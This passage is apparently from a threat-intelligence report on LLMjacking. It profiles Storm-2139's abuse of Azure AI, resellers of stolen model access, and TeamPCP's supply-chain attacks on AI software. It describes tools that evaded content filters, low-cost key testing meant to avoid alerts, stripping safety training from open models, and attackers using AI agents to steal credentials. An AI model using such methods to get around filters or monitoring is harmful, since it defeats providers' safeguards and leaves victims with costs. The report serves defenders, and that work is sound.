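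Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* (2025) calls the case LLMjacking, which it was for the customers, although the thieves wanted an image model. Microsoft alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used up money in their accounts. It doesn't give the number of customers or the size of their bills. The anonymous email that mentions 3,500 users also mentions potential thefts of millions from Azure, a figure that deserves no more weight than the user count.

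A company whose key was stolen could also have received a warning about pictures it never asked for. Under the procedure in the complaint, Microsoft emails a customer whose account shows confirmed abuse, and may suspend the account if the abuse is severe or continues. The customer agreement makes customers responsible for what their own users do. Microsoft doesn't report that any customer received such a warning over a stolen key. It says it helped the affected customers improve their security, but doesn't say whether it refunded them.

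Microsoft's own losses were computing time, several months of work by its staff and lawyers, and any damage the pictures did to its reputation. The only sum it gives is "at least $5,000", which is the minimum for one of its legal claims. Microsoft says the real cost was well above that.

Other providers probably suffered losses too. Microsoft's complaint accuses the network of attacking other AI services, and teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google among the apparent targets. Microsoft's case does not cover any losses to those companies or their customers.

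### The seizure and the reaction to it

The court let Microsoft take over a website that the company considered essential to the operation. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own server, where investigators could study it, and that the court also let Microsoft demand evidence from other companies sooner than usual. Microsoft also shut down a code repository linked to the defendants, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Microsoft Sues Hackers for Manipulating Azure OpenAI Service*. The repository was on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

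In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada, an assistant general counsel at Microsoft, wrote in January 2025 that the seizure would help the company find out who was behind the services and how they made money. Members of the network soon discussed the case on channels that Microsoft was already watching, and tried to guess who the ten John Does were. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email, dated 11 January, the day after the filings became public, named Drago as someone who used and sold Azure access. The sender of the anonymous email about the 3,500 users accused Drago and Asakuri, among others, and called them professionals.

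Members also doxed the lawyers, posting their names, personal details and, in some cases, photographs. The writer of one post that Microsoft reproduced had taken contact details from the court documents and claimed to have enough material to make cards of the lawyers. Doxing can lead to harassment or identity theft, so it belongs in the profile both as damage and as a warning to other companies considering suing such a group.

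Microsoft says that the tips helped it name defendants. Such tips are useful but risky evidence, since a person who fears a lawsuit has a reason to blame someone else. One forum post that Microsoft reproduced claims that Fiz had revealed his real first name through accounts on two programming sites, and another links to a LinkedIn profile. Microsoft also had court-ordered evidence, which may be much stronger, but it has not published it. Someone who has seen that evidence might have high confidence in the identification of Fiz, but medium confidence is more reasonable for everyone else.

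In its February post, Microsoft takes the reaction as proof that the lawsuit disrupted the network and deterred its members. The lawsuit certainly frightened some of them, but they may not have stopped. De3u ran on users' own computers, and at least three people had their own versions of the proxy, so copies of both tools must have survived the loss of one website. There is also a small sign of persistence in the complaint, where Microsoft alleges that the defendants continued the scheme until at least January 2025, four months after it had replaced the stolen keys. That date is uncertain because the word "DATE" follows it in the text, apparently a placeholder that the lawyers forgot to fill in.

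### Microsoft's legal claims

Microsoft makes seven claims, but not all of them against every defendant. The most straightforward is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which forbids accessing computers without permission. Microsoft also makes two similar claims under Virginia law, that the defendants interfered with its computers and with its customer contracts. It does not bring any of these three claims against CG-Dot, whose version of the proxy was for Google's cloud.

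Two claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work and supplying tools to do so. Microsoft argues that its Azure software, including the content filters, is creative work, and that the system of keys is the lock. A defendant could reply that using a genuine key, even a stolen one, doesn't bypass the lock. Microsoft's case is stronger where it alleges that the tools manipulated requests and evaded the filters. The law allows $200 to $2,500 for each violation, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 violations under each claim. For 2,500 violations, the total would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

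The trademark claim depends on the provenance label, which contains Microsoft's name. Microsoft argues that the label may lead people to think it made or approved the abusive pictures. It also objects that the tools could remove the label. Both allegations can be true of different pictures, but the trademark claim can only cover those that kept the label.

The racketeering claim matters most for the profile, because it requires Microsoft to show that the defendants worked together. It is brought under RICO, a law written to target organised crime, which lets a successful plaintiff recover three times its losses. Microsoft alleges that the six suppliers and Does 4 to 7 were members of one continuing enterprise. It leaves Does 8 to 10 out of both this claim and the trademark claim.

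There is some evidence that Storm-2139 is a single enterprise. The suppliers used the same proxy software, and Microsoft says that at least two of the defendants are known associates. But separate businesses can use the same software, especially when the code is in an online repository. The emails to the lawyers could also have come from rival sellers who used a common tool and were glad to see a competitor in court. The consultant at Fernhill Lamps faced a smaller version of this problem when two thefts led back to the same three addresses. Storm-2139 could be a gang, or it could be a small market that Microsoft has given one name. We can't tell which from the public evidence, so medium confidence in a single organisation seems too high.

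### What became of the case

*Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a database entry from the legal news service Law360, lists the case as before Judge Michael Nachmanoff. Its title matches the amended complaint, not the original against ten Does, which weakly suggests that the court accepted the amendment. A money judgment might be of limited use, because collecting it from someone in Iran would be very difficult. Microsoft had already obtained the website and the power to demand records, which may have been its main goals.

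Criminal charges would have more effect on the people involved. In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer members of the network to law enforcement agencies in the United States and abroad, and by May it was making referrals. As of July 2026, its list of past cases included no judgment, charge or arrest over Storm-2139. The list did include arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another, so Microsoft does publicise such results. An investigation could still be under way in secret.

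Microsoft claims in the list that it cut off the group's revenue. It gives no revenue figures from before or after the seizure and does not say whether the members or their tools returned. Other groups have since sold stolen access on a larger scale, but that is not evidence of what Storm-2139's members did.

### The blank fields

Several parts of the profile are missing or incomplete. Microsoft knows of "tiers of service and payment" but has published no prices. The anonymous email accuses the proxy operators of lying about donations, which could mean that they asked for money or that they told users the keys were gifts. The profile also lacks the date the scheme began, the number of customers who lost keys, and the number of people who bought access.

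The most important gap in the profile is how the group got the keys. Masada wrote in January 2025 that the group had used keys "scraped from public websites", and the February post gives the same explanation. The May 2025 article attributes the exposure to customers who had left their keys on a public platform. But Microsoft says in the complaint, where a mistake would have more serious consequences, that it does not know precisely how the defendants got all of the keys. It adds that thieves can also take keys from private systems during a data breach, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data.

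These statements are compatible if some of the keys came from public pages and the rest from somewhere else. The distinction matters to other customers because a company can find and remove a key in its own public code within an hour, but that won't help if the thief has already been inside its network.

Microsoft also does not say who stole the keys. It accuses the defendants of theft as a group, but its descriptions of individual defendants allege only that they possessed stolen keys or had access to them. If the defendants bought the keys, the thief is not in the complaint and could have kept supplying other sellers after the website was gone.

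## How did stolen access to models become a business?

Microsoft noticed Storm-2139 in July 2024, two months after the security firm Sysdig published the first report on LLMjacking. According to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*, the attacker in Sysdig's report broke into an ordinary web application through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building such applications, and looked for Amazon cloud credentials. The attacker then tried to reach the Claude models that the account's owner could rent from Amazon. One of the attacker's scripts could check credentials for ten AI services. It sent the models no real questions, only enough to learn what each credential allowed and its quota. Someone who wants free answers needs only one working key, so a script like this is more useful to someone who has many credentials and plans to sell them.

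Sysdig estimated that such a thief could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, though this figure did not come from an actual victim's bill. Later in 2024 it raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day, because attackers had begun switching on expensive models themselves, such as Claude 3 Opus, instead of relying on those the victim already used. A thief who uses up the victim's quota also locks the victim out of its own models. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, during a surge in July 2024.

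The resellers' main tool, a type of reverse proxy, is older than the word LLMjacking. Its apparent ancestor came out in April 2023, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Later versions added passwords, made their web pages unreadable to casual visitors and stopped recording users' prompts. Communities formed around these proxies on the message board 4chan and the chat service Discord.

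By the winter of 2024–25, the proxies' operators were adding new models soon after their release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and Sysdig found stolen access to it within days. DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and was available through the proxies the next day. Adding it presumably took little work, because a stolen DeepSeek key would have worked for the new model at once, but the speed suggests that the operators had customers who would ask for it. DeepSeek was also far cheaper than its rivals, so saving money can't have been the only attraction of stolen access.

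The trade grew quickly in 2026. Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group told journalists that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but now saw a whole ecosystem forming. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* also quotes him as saying that private AI accounts fetch little on criminal forums, while company accounts sell well. Google's September report found that there were many more buyers and sellers than before and that average prices had more than doubled within the year. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* adds that buyers mostly want commercial models, such as Claude and Gemini, and coding tools, such as Cursor Pro and Devin. If prices rose despite the additional sellers, demand probably grew faster than supply, but the average could also have risen because sellers now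 offer more company accounts.

### How thieves and resellers divide the work

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published the fullest account of the trade on 2 November 2026. They found that some groups specialise in breaking into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM mixers, services that pool stolen access to many models and resell it. Between the break-in and the sale, someone has to test the access and often widen it.

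Keys can be easy to find because developers accidentally publish them. Truffle Security, a firm that searches for leaked credentials, found roughly 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The count includes credentials for services other than AI. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that one key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

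Some owners of exposed keys had followed Google's advice that keys for its Maps service were not secret and could go straight into a web page's code. If a developer later switched on the Gemini API in the same project, the old Maps key also gave access to Gemini, and Google gave no warning. Truffle found 2,863 such keys. According to Xakep's *Из-за украденного хакерами API-ключа разработчик потратил на Gemini 82 000 долларов* (2026), Google dismissed Truffle's report in November 2025 as intended behaviour, then accepted it as a bug after Truffle produced examples from Google's own infrastructure.

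In Mandiant's cases, attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Such a credential is worth more than an API key because, with enough permissions, it also lets a thief create new keys and rent hardware. Attackers have also begun to automate the search for credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who set up AI agents inside a victim's cloud and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

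Attackers then need to test the keys without alerting their owners. One group in Google's study asked each model for a one-token answer. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage. Antipov (2026) explains in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that a reply proves the key works but costs almost nothing, so it does not trigger alarms for heavy use.

The security firm Wiz followed two keys from theft to mass use. They had leaked through one of at least 14 developer platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. In both cases, the first unauthorised request came within 30 minutes of the theft, from a home internet address that was being used to test several organisations' keys at once. The first key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz takes to be checks that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, someone made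 about 800,000 calls with it in 30 hours. The second key appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, where a single address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours.

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the same version of the same program had examined both keys before the mass use. This suggests that the same party tested both keys, though different people may have stolen them. Wiz found no shared weakness behind the 14 incidents and does not attribute them all to one group.

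A thief with a stolen cloud credential may still have to expand its permissions before using a model. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, by Shivam, describes a May 2026 case that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. The cloud service at first refused the intruder access to its models. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the sign-up steps in the administrator's console. In another intrusion, which Google reported in September, the attacker requested a larger quota of graphics processors in the victim's name, then rented several large machines.

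Intruders also prepare for the owner to revoke the first stolen credential. In Mandiant's cases, some created their own accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for optimising bills. Others searched code and databases for more passwords, so an intruder may still have access after a company replaces only the key linked to the charges on its invoice.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In January 2026 the firm Pillar Security described a campaign it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which one operator allegedly ran every stage, from searching for targets to selling access. Pillar attributed the campaign to someone who uses the alias Hecker. Its evidence was about 35,000 attack sessions recorded on honeypots, which are decoy systems that Pillar had deliberately left exposed.

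According to Pillar, the operation found its targets through public scanning services, which index machines connected to the internet. It looked for AI servers that answered requests without a password, including some that companies used to run open-weight models themselves. Machines tied to an online marketplace then tested what each server could do. Techzine reports that the marketplace sold access at 40 to 60 percent below the retail price.

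A company that owns such a server may have no API key to lose and may never see an unusual bill. Strangers' requests take up hardware it has already paid for, and its staff may notice only that the model has become slow. To stop the requests, the company has to put a login in front of the server or take it off the internet, because replacing keys would not help.

The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of the operation's size. They were attacks on decoys, so they measure attempts rather than how many companies lost anything. They also came from more than one attacker. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate actor who was looking for MCP servers and had no evident link to the marketplace.

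The shared machines seem to justify medium confidence that whoever ran the marketplace also tested the servers, but only low confidence that one person did everything, since a seller can buy lists of exposed servers from someone else. Pillar alleges that Hecker was behind the operation. The methods needed only about "intermediate" skill on the STIX scale, because public services did much of the searching.

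### UNC6993 and the LLM mixers

UNC6993, the group whose fake portal collected users' tokens, worked mainly through companies' cloud accounts. In the case Google describes, it got into a victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account key, a credential meant for programs instead of people. It then reached an AI API, tried to generate more keys and switched on related services. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google as saying the group was soon responsible for more than $100,000 in charges.

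The portal invited visitors to join a group of LLM users, so UNC6993 was also targeting individuals who wanted access to models. A group that uses both methods can replace its supply when one of them stops working. UNC6993's motive was almost certainly money. The extra keys it made suggest a stock for sale, but someone who only wanted to keep using the account might also make them as a precaution, so resale warrants only medium confidence. The members' skill was at least "intermediate", since they had to find their way around a company's cloud and knew how to get past a second login check.

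UNC6993 is one of several attackers Google describes in this trade. In one investigation, Google saw two separate clusters cooperate to break into a company's AI systems and make money from them. Another attacker signed victims up to pay-as-you-go contracts for premium models, then repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts to get around rate limits. This attacker also watched the victim's billing page to track the rising cost. Yet another set up public proxies inside the victim's cloud and offered several companies' models under a made-up brand, D1337-KAIROS.

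A mixer works much like the company gateway described earlier, and also meters each customer's usage. Mixers use some of the same open-source software. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that the customer pays the mixer, while the model provider bills the company whose key the mixer used. The main technical difference from a legitimate gateway is that a mixer keeps losing keys as their owners find out, so it has to hold many and switch between them.

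One mixer in Google's study never handled some of its keys. The attacker registered a web address that resembled the address of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to route the company's AI access into a resale service. Paying customers then used up the victim's quotas. An employee who glanced at the records may have mistaken the traffic for the company's own.

### The economics of Jet Night

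Jet Night, one of the mixers, sold an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month and claimed it included the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that one actor who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

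This comes to about $2 a call. At that price, a subscriber would use up the monthly fee in 30 calls, which a coding assistant can make in an afternoon. Jet Night would have needed one month's fee from almost 17,000 subscribers to pay for those eight hours at official prices.

The true cost per call was probably below $2. In the summary quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Google puts the figure of $100,000 "in a single day" first, which would be odd if one company had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours. The million may include use before or after the burst. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a $2 call would also have to process 400,000 tokens, or roughly three novels. A coding tool that sends a large project to the model can do that, but half a million such calls in a row seems like a lot.

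Wiz's two cases give a much lower cost per call. About 2.5 million calls cost a little over $100,000 at list prices, which is about four cents per call, or roughly six cents per successful call. At four cents, $60 buys 1,500 calls. Someone who runs a coding assistant all day could still exceed that in a month, so an unlimited $60 plan would lose money on its heaviest users if Jet Night had to pay list price.

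Press reports differ on how fast such bills grow. TechRadar, writing about Google's study, reported bills of $100,000 "in minutes" and even six-digit costs in six minutes, but the passages it quotes from Google don't support that. Google wrote of large spikes "in a matter of hours" and of more than $100,000 in a day. Even if the Jet Night victim's entire loss fell within the eight hours, the first $100,000 would have taken about 48 minutes at a steady rate.

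Google saw a thief supplying Jet Night with stolen keys. Google also infers from the price gap that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys, but the gap alone is weaker evidence, because other resellers charge even less and get their access through free credits or unpaid bills.

The company whose key Jet Night used is billed first but may not end up paying. If the provider cancels the charges, it bears the cost of the computing, which is presumably less than the list price. If it insists on payment, it earns its full price for serving the thief's customers. A Mexican developer wrote on Reddit that thieves had used his company's key to run up $82,314 in Gemini charges in 48 hours. The three-person company normally paid about $180 a month, so the charges equaled 38 years of ordinary use. By his account, Google's support staff replied that Google secures the platform and customers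 must protect their own keys. He said that paying even a third would bankrupt the business. Xakep doesn't say how the dispute ended. Google's position is reasonable when a customer has been careless, but much less so for the Maps keys that Google had told developers to publish.

Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks they likely happened because victims had discovered the theft and revoked their keys. An ordinary reseller can buy more capacity when it runs short, but doing so would have cost Jet Night far more than its subscribers paid, so it had to wait for more stolen keys. Its "unlimited" plan probably made the outages worse, because customers who paid nothing extra for each request had no reason to limit their use, and heavy use draws the victim's attention.

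Older proxies were more careful to avoid detection. Sysdig found one that held 55 DeepSeek keys, and Dark Reading explains that the operators spread requests thinly across many accounts so that no single owner would notice. Some sellers now promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. That promise makes sense only if the seller expects a steady supply of new accounts.

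### Who buys, and why?

Many of the proxies' early users were not professional criminals. Sysdig found that some used the proxies to make sexual material, write malicious scripts or get help with school essays. Others lived in Russia, Iran or China and wanted ChatGPT, which they could not use openly.

The firm Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that talk about AI grew by 45 percent, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent and of phishing by 8.5 percent. Bitsight thinks police takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. Posts are also a poor guide to sales, since a subject can be popular on a forum long before many people pay for it.

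MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool that Bitsight found for sale, shows why an attacker might want keys in bulk. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets, which the program then searches for weaknesses at the key owner's expense. The seller runs no model and so has no large computing bill. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but this figure comes from the product's own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify it. Bitsight expects thieves to start selling keys specifically to power such tools.

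A company whose key ends up in MONST3R-AI pays for attacks on strangers. The provider's records will also show the company's account as the source of the requests, so the provider or the police could question the company about them.

Bitsight also found signs that the market for stolen keys is limited. Jailbreaks were still the most popular subject, and talk of them grew by about three quarters, but the more skilled members were turning to open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek. They can run these models on rented servers, where no provider reads the requests or closes the account, and some remove the safety training themselves. This may be better than a stolen key for a criminal who wants a model that never refuses, but someone who needs the most capable commercial model still has to buy or steal access.

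Buyers run risks too. A mixer's operator can read their prompts, as the operator of Storm-2139's proxy could, and may secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one advertised. Buyers seeking anonymity also give their details to criminal services, which can be hacked. A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users earlier in 2026.

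### Access without a stolen key

Some cheap resellers are not LLMjackers. Poison Claude, which Okta's Kirk and his colleague Mathew Woodyard investigated, says on its website that it opens accounts to collect free bonus credits, such as $100 from Amazon for using Bedrock. It pools these accounts and charges customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. If that is true, the loss falls on Amazon, which gave the credit to someone who never intended to become a genuine customer, rather than on a company whose account was stolen.

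The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that a configuration error revealed 881 users, of whom the service counted 872 as active. It is implausible that 99 percent of them were actually using the service, so "active" probably means that the account was open. If all 881 paid $60 a month, as Jet Night's subscribers do, the operator would take in about $53,000 a month, which is small compared with the losses in Google's study.

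Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) summarises a write-up by Matt Lenhard, which lists other ways to get model access without paying. Some fraudsters sign up to pay later, perhaps with a stolen card, and make sure no card works when the bill is due. Others pay a minimum in advance, use as much as they can, then have the bank reverse the payment. These tricks mostly cost the provider money. Lenhard also describes people who take apart consumer apps with AI features, or hijack badly made support chatbots, to send their own requests through them. In those cases the app's developer pays, much as the owner of a stolen key does.

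The prices of the various resellers overlap so much that a buyer can't tell from the discount where the access came from.

| Offer | Price | Likely source of the access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizarre Bazaar's marketplace | 40 to 60 percent below retail | Exposed servers, according to Pillar | Techzine |
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, against $100 to $250 | Stolen keys, according to Google | Help Net Security |
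| Poison Claude | 5 to 15 percent of the official price | Free credits, according to its own website | The Hacker News |
| CloseRouter, for the GLM model | $0.053 per million input tokens, against $1.12 | Unknown | Help Net Security |
| The cheapest offers Google found on underground markets | Up to 97 percent off | Mixed or unknown | LB.ua |

CloseRouter's price for GLM, about 95 percent below the official one, is suspicious but does not prove theft. GLM is an open-weight model, so a reseller could run it on its own machines, or on someone else's, without using an account at the official provider.

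Poison Claude earns only $5 to $15 from each $100 free credit, so it must open hundreds of accounts to take in a few thousand dollars. This supports Lenhard's advice to make sign-up harder. If each new account required a phone number or card that cost the fraudster $15 to obtain, the scheme would no longer be profitable. This would not stop thieves who use a legitimate company's existing account.

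### Which defences worked?

Revoking the key is the only measure that clearly hurt a reseller in these cases, since it probably caused Jet Night's outages. But Mandiant's clients had already lost up to $1 million before their keys were revoked, and the Mexican developer acted only after 48 hours of charges had built up.

Automatic rate limits took effect sooner. In CrowdStrike's case, they cut the traffic back after the intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. Many of the requests seemed to come from the intruder's own customers, who would then have found the service slow or broken. But the attacker in Google's study kept creating short-lived accounts to get around such limits, so they work best when they apply to the whole organisation rather than to each account.

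Restrictions on a single key gave only limited protection. The second key that Wiz followed had some restrictions, yet more than a million of the 1.7 million calls made with it succeeded, or about 60 percent. About 90 percent of calls with the first key succeeded. The restrictions may explain the difference, but so may a crowded resale pool sending requests faster than the service would accept them.

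One victim had four days and the other seven between the first test of the key and its mass use. Replacing the key at any point in that time would have prevented nearly all the cost, but neither victim did so. A company that watches only its spending won't notice a one-token test. If it also checks where requests come from, it could notice one sent from a home internet address with a key that only its own servers use. After Wiz warned the platform Northflank on 30 October, Northflank told customers, as a precaution, to assume that all the keys and passwords they had stored there were compromised and to replace them. Some users did report unauthorised use of their AI keys.

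Companies that don't use AI can watch for AI services being switched on. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder switched on services that had been off, and TechRadar reports that Google advises treating any such change as a serious security event. An alert on that change would come before the first expensive request to a model. Google also recommends budget alerts and spending caps, and ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* adds that security staff, as well as the finance department, should see the billing data. A firm cap would limit the loss whatever the thief did. No published case describes a cap stopping an attack, perhaps because a company whose cap had worked would have little reason to bring in Mandiant's investigators.

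Action against the sellers has had mixed results. Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which shields the seller's website. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, where new customers would see it, but apparently declined to act against the separate address that handles customers' requests. Existing customers could therefore keep using the service.

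## Who attacks AI through the software that developers install?

TeamPCP, also known as UNC6780, is the best-documented group that steals keys by tampering with software that developers install. Developers' machines hold the keys that their programs use, so a thief can get many at once this way. Sellers of stolen access always need new keys because owners revoke the old ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google has seen TeamPCP collect credentials for AI tools and sell them to other criminals.

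Australian police have charged two alleged members, so the identity entry in this profile is fuller than most. The charges are still allegations.

### Who belongs to TeamPCP?

Police arrested the two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August 2026. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports eight charges against the younger man and six against the other, including supplying data for use in computer crime. According to Martin's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026), police believe both were "principal participants" and that the group paid them in cryptocurrency. American prosecutors have indicted the younger man, Ruben Thomson, for conspiring to break the federal hacking law, according to ThePrint.

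It is less clear who led the group. In an unofficial transcript of the police press conference, ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an FBI representative calls Thomson the alleged leader. When a journalist asked the Australian commander, Graeme Marshall, to confirm this, he said only that both men were alleged members.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identifies Ellis, a TeamPCP spokesman it interviewed in July, as Thomson. It traced him through years of reused email addresses, passwords and nicknames. An account in Thomson's name on HackerOne, a site that rewards people for reporting security flaws, used a nickname that several security firms had already linked to TeamPCP. Google had earlier traced some of the group's connections to South Africa. That may have been correct, because the same person had told other hackers that he lived between two countries.

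Ellis said he had stopped working for TeamPCP in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM, and that at least one other person had taken over. As a suspect, he has a reason to say he left before the group's best-known attacks. But the FBI says it is investigating other people in several countries, so someone else could have taken over.

Accounts of the group's structure conflict too. Marshall described a "highly organised syndicate", while Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, called it a "peer community". Larsen's description fits the public evidence better. KrebsOnSecurity found TeamPCP's members in a group chat whose administrators included people from separate extortion operations, and the others in the chat often did not know where Ellis was. Police may know more, since they seized 100 terabytes of data from one address.

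Google classes the group as financially motivated, and money was clearly one motive. Ellis claimed to have earned about $20,000 in all. One of the charges against Thomson is dealing with proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000. Both figures could be right if he handled money for other people, but he also had good reason to understate his income.

Some of TeamPCP's activities made no money. It released a program that wiped computers with Iranian settings, gave away the source code of its malware, and helped run a supply-chain attack contest with a prize of $1,000. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, thinks a mixture of money, disruption, attention and ideology motivated its members. Personal gain and notoriety are the best-supported motives. KrebsOnSecurity found that one member was active in an Australian neo-Nazi organisation, but nothing it published suggests that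 this affected the group's choice of victims.

### From a security scanner to GitHub

Developers build programs largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many of the projects behind these packages keep their code on GitHub. Anyone who steals a project's publishing credential can release a malicious version under the project's name.

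Pluto Security's *TeamPCP/ UNC6780* (2026), a chronology that reconciles reports from many companies, starts the main chain of attacks with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. On 27 February, an attacker sent the project a pull request (a proposed change to its code). GitHub's automated checks ran on the proposal with access to a secret token, which the attacker stole. Aqua tried to replace the token on 1 March, but the replacement was incomplete and the attacker kept access.

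On 19 March TeamPCP changed nearly all of Trivy's version labels to point to SANDCLOCK, a program that steals credentials. A company that requested an old, trusted version by its label received the malware instead. Trivy was a good target because companies run it automatically inside their build systems, the servers that turn source code into finished software.

TeamPCP used credentials stolen in this way to publish malicious versions of other projects, including LiteLLM. It then used LiteLLM's credentials to gain access to the software of Telnyx, a communications company. The table gives Pluto Security's figures for four of the incidents.

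| Date in 2026 | Software | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Exposed for about 12 hours; 474 public code repositories ran the malware |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | On PyPI for about 3 hours; 1,705 other packages fetched it automatically |
| 11 May | TanStack, a toolkit for web applications | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages |
| 18 May | Nx Console, an extension for a code editor | Available for 18 minutes; about 6,000 developers' machines ran it |

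Three hours was enough to do serious harm with LiteLLM, because it is in 36 percent of the cloud environments that the security firm Wiz monitors. The group also reached Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' answers, and the packages that programs use to call models from the French company Mistral.

Most of the 37 incidents in the chronology involve software unrelated to AI, such as a password manager and tools for drawing charts. Infosecurity Magazine summarizes TeamPCP's main targets as "AI environments and software dependencies", but the software dependencies seem to matter more. The group went after whatever many developers installed, and by 2026 that included a lot of AI software.

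The attack on Nx Console began with GitHub credentials stolen in the TanStack attack from a developer at Nrwl, the company that makes Nx Console. A week later, the attacker used them to publish the malicious extension. One of the people who installed it worked at GitHub, and the attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories and offered them for sale for more than $50,000.

Pluto Security rates its confidence in each link of the chain and acknowledges that no known stolen credential connects the March attacks to the May attack on TanStack. That link, in the middle of the chain, therefore depends on similar methods. On 12 May, TeamPCP published its worm, a program that spreads by itself from one package to the next. Anyone could then use it, so similar methods became weaker evidence.

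### How much damage did TeamPCP do?

The police estimate that the malicious code "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations, and that the group stole over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put the cleanup cost at hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide. Pluto Security gives nearly the same figures for credentials and data but labels them as self-reported. The police did not explain at the press conference how they arrived at their numbers, so they may have confirmed the group's claims from other evidence or only repeated them.

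The police figures also don't separate AI keys from other credentials, so they don't show how much the group contributed to the trade in stolen model access. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group said only that the LiteLLM attack could expose a considerable number of AI keys.

Other gangs did part of the damage. TeamPCP announced a partnership with the Vect ransomware group on 30 March and also worked with the extortion group LAPSUS$. Another group, ShinyHunters, claims to have used credentials from the Trivy attack to copy more than 300 private repositories from Cisco, some containing AI products. In a July warning to companies, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the FBI said it expects partners to keep using stolen credentials long after the first break-in. A company that removed the malware but kept its old credentials is therefore still at risk.

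### How DUSTMAKER steals from build systems

The group uses credential-stealing malware that Google calls DUSTMAKER. The FBI's notice lists four of the group's programs under other names. One of them, the worm Mini Shai-Hulud, may well be DUSTMAKER, because researchers report that both take login tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines. Medium confidence in this match seems right, since different programs can use the same technique.

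A build server that publishes packages needs a credential for the registry. Companies usually encrypt such credentials in storage and hide them in logs, but the server has to decrypt them to use them, and malware on the same server can then read them from memory. The malware usually arrives in an infected package that the project has installed, so the project's developers start it themselves.

The stolen token also helps the attacker pass a common security check. Registries can attach a certificate that proves which project's build system produced a package. In these cases, the package came from a server that the attacker controlled. Malware published through the project's real build system gets a genuine certificate, so programs that check the certificate will accept the package.

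The FBI recommends temporary credentials with as few permissions as possible, which limit the damage but would not always prevent it. The tokens stolen in the TanStack attack were short-lived, but the attacker used them before they expired. Some projects also require a person to approve each release. If the stolen token had administrator rights, later malware based on TeamPCP's code could remove that requirement, publish the package, and then restore the requirement.

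Companies that only install packages have a simpler defence: waiting before they install a new version. The FBI suggests refusing any version less than about seven days old. That rule would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Nx Console, which were both removed within hours. GitHub added a three-day delay to its automatic update tool in late July. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions.

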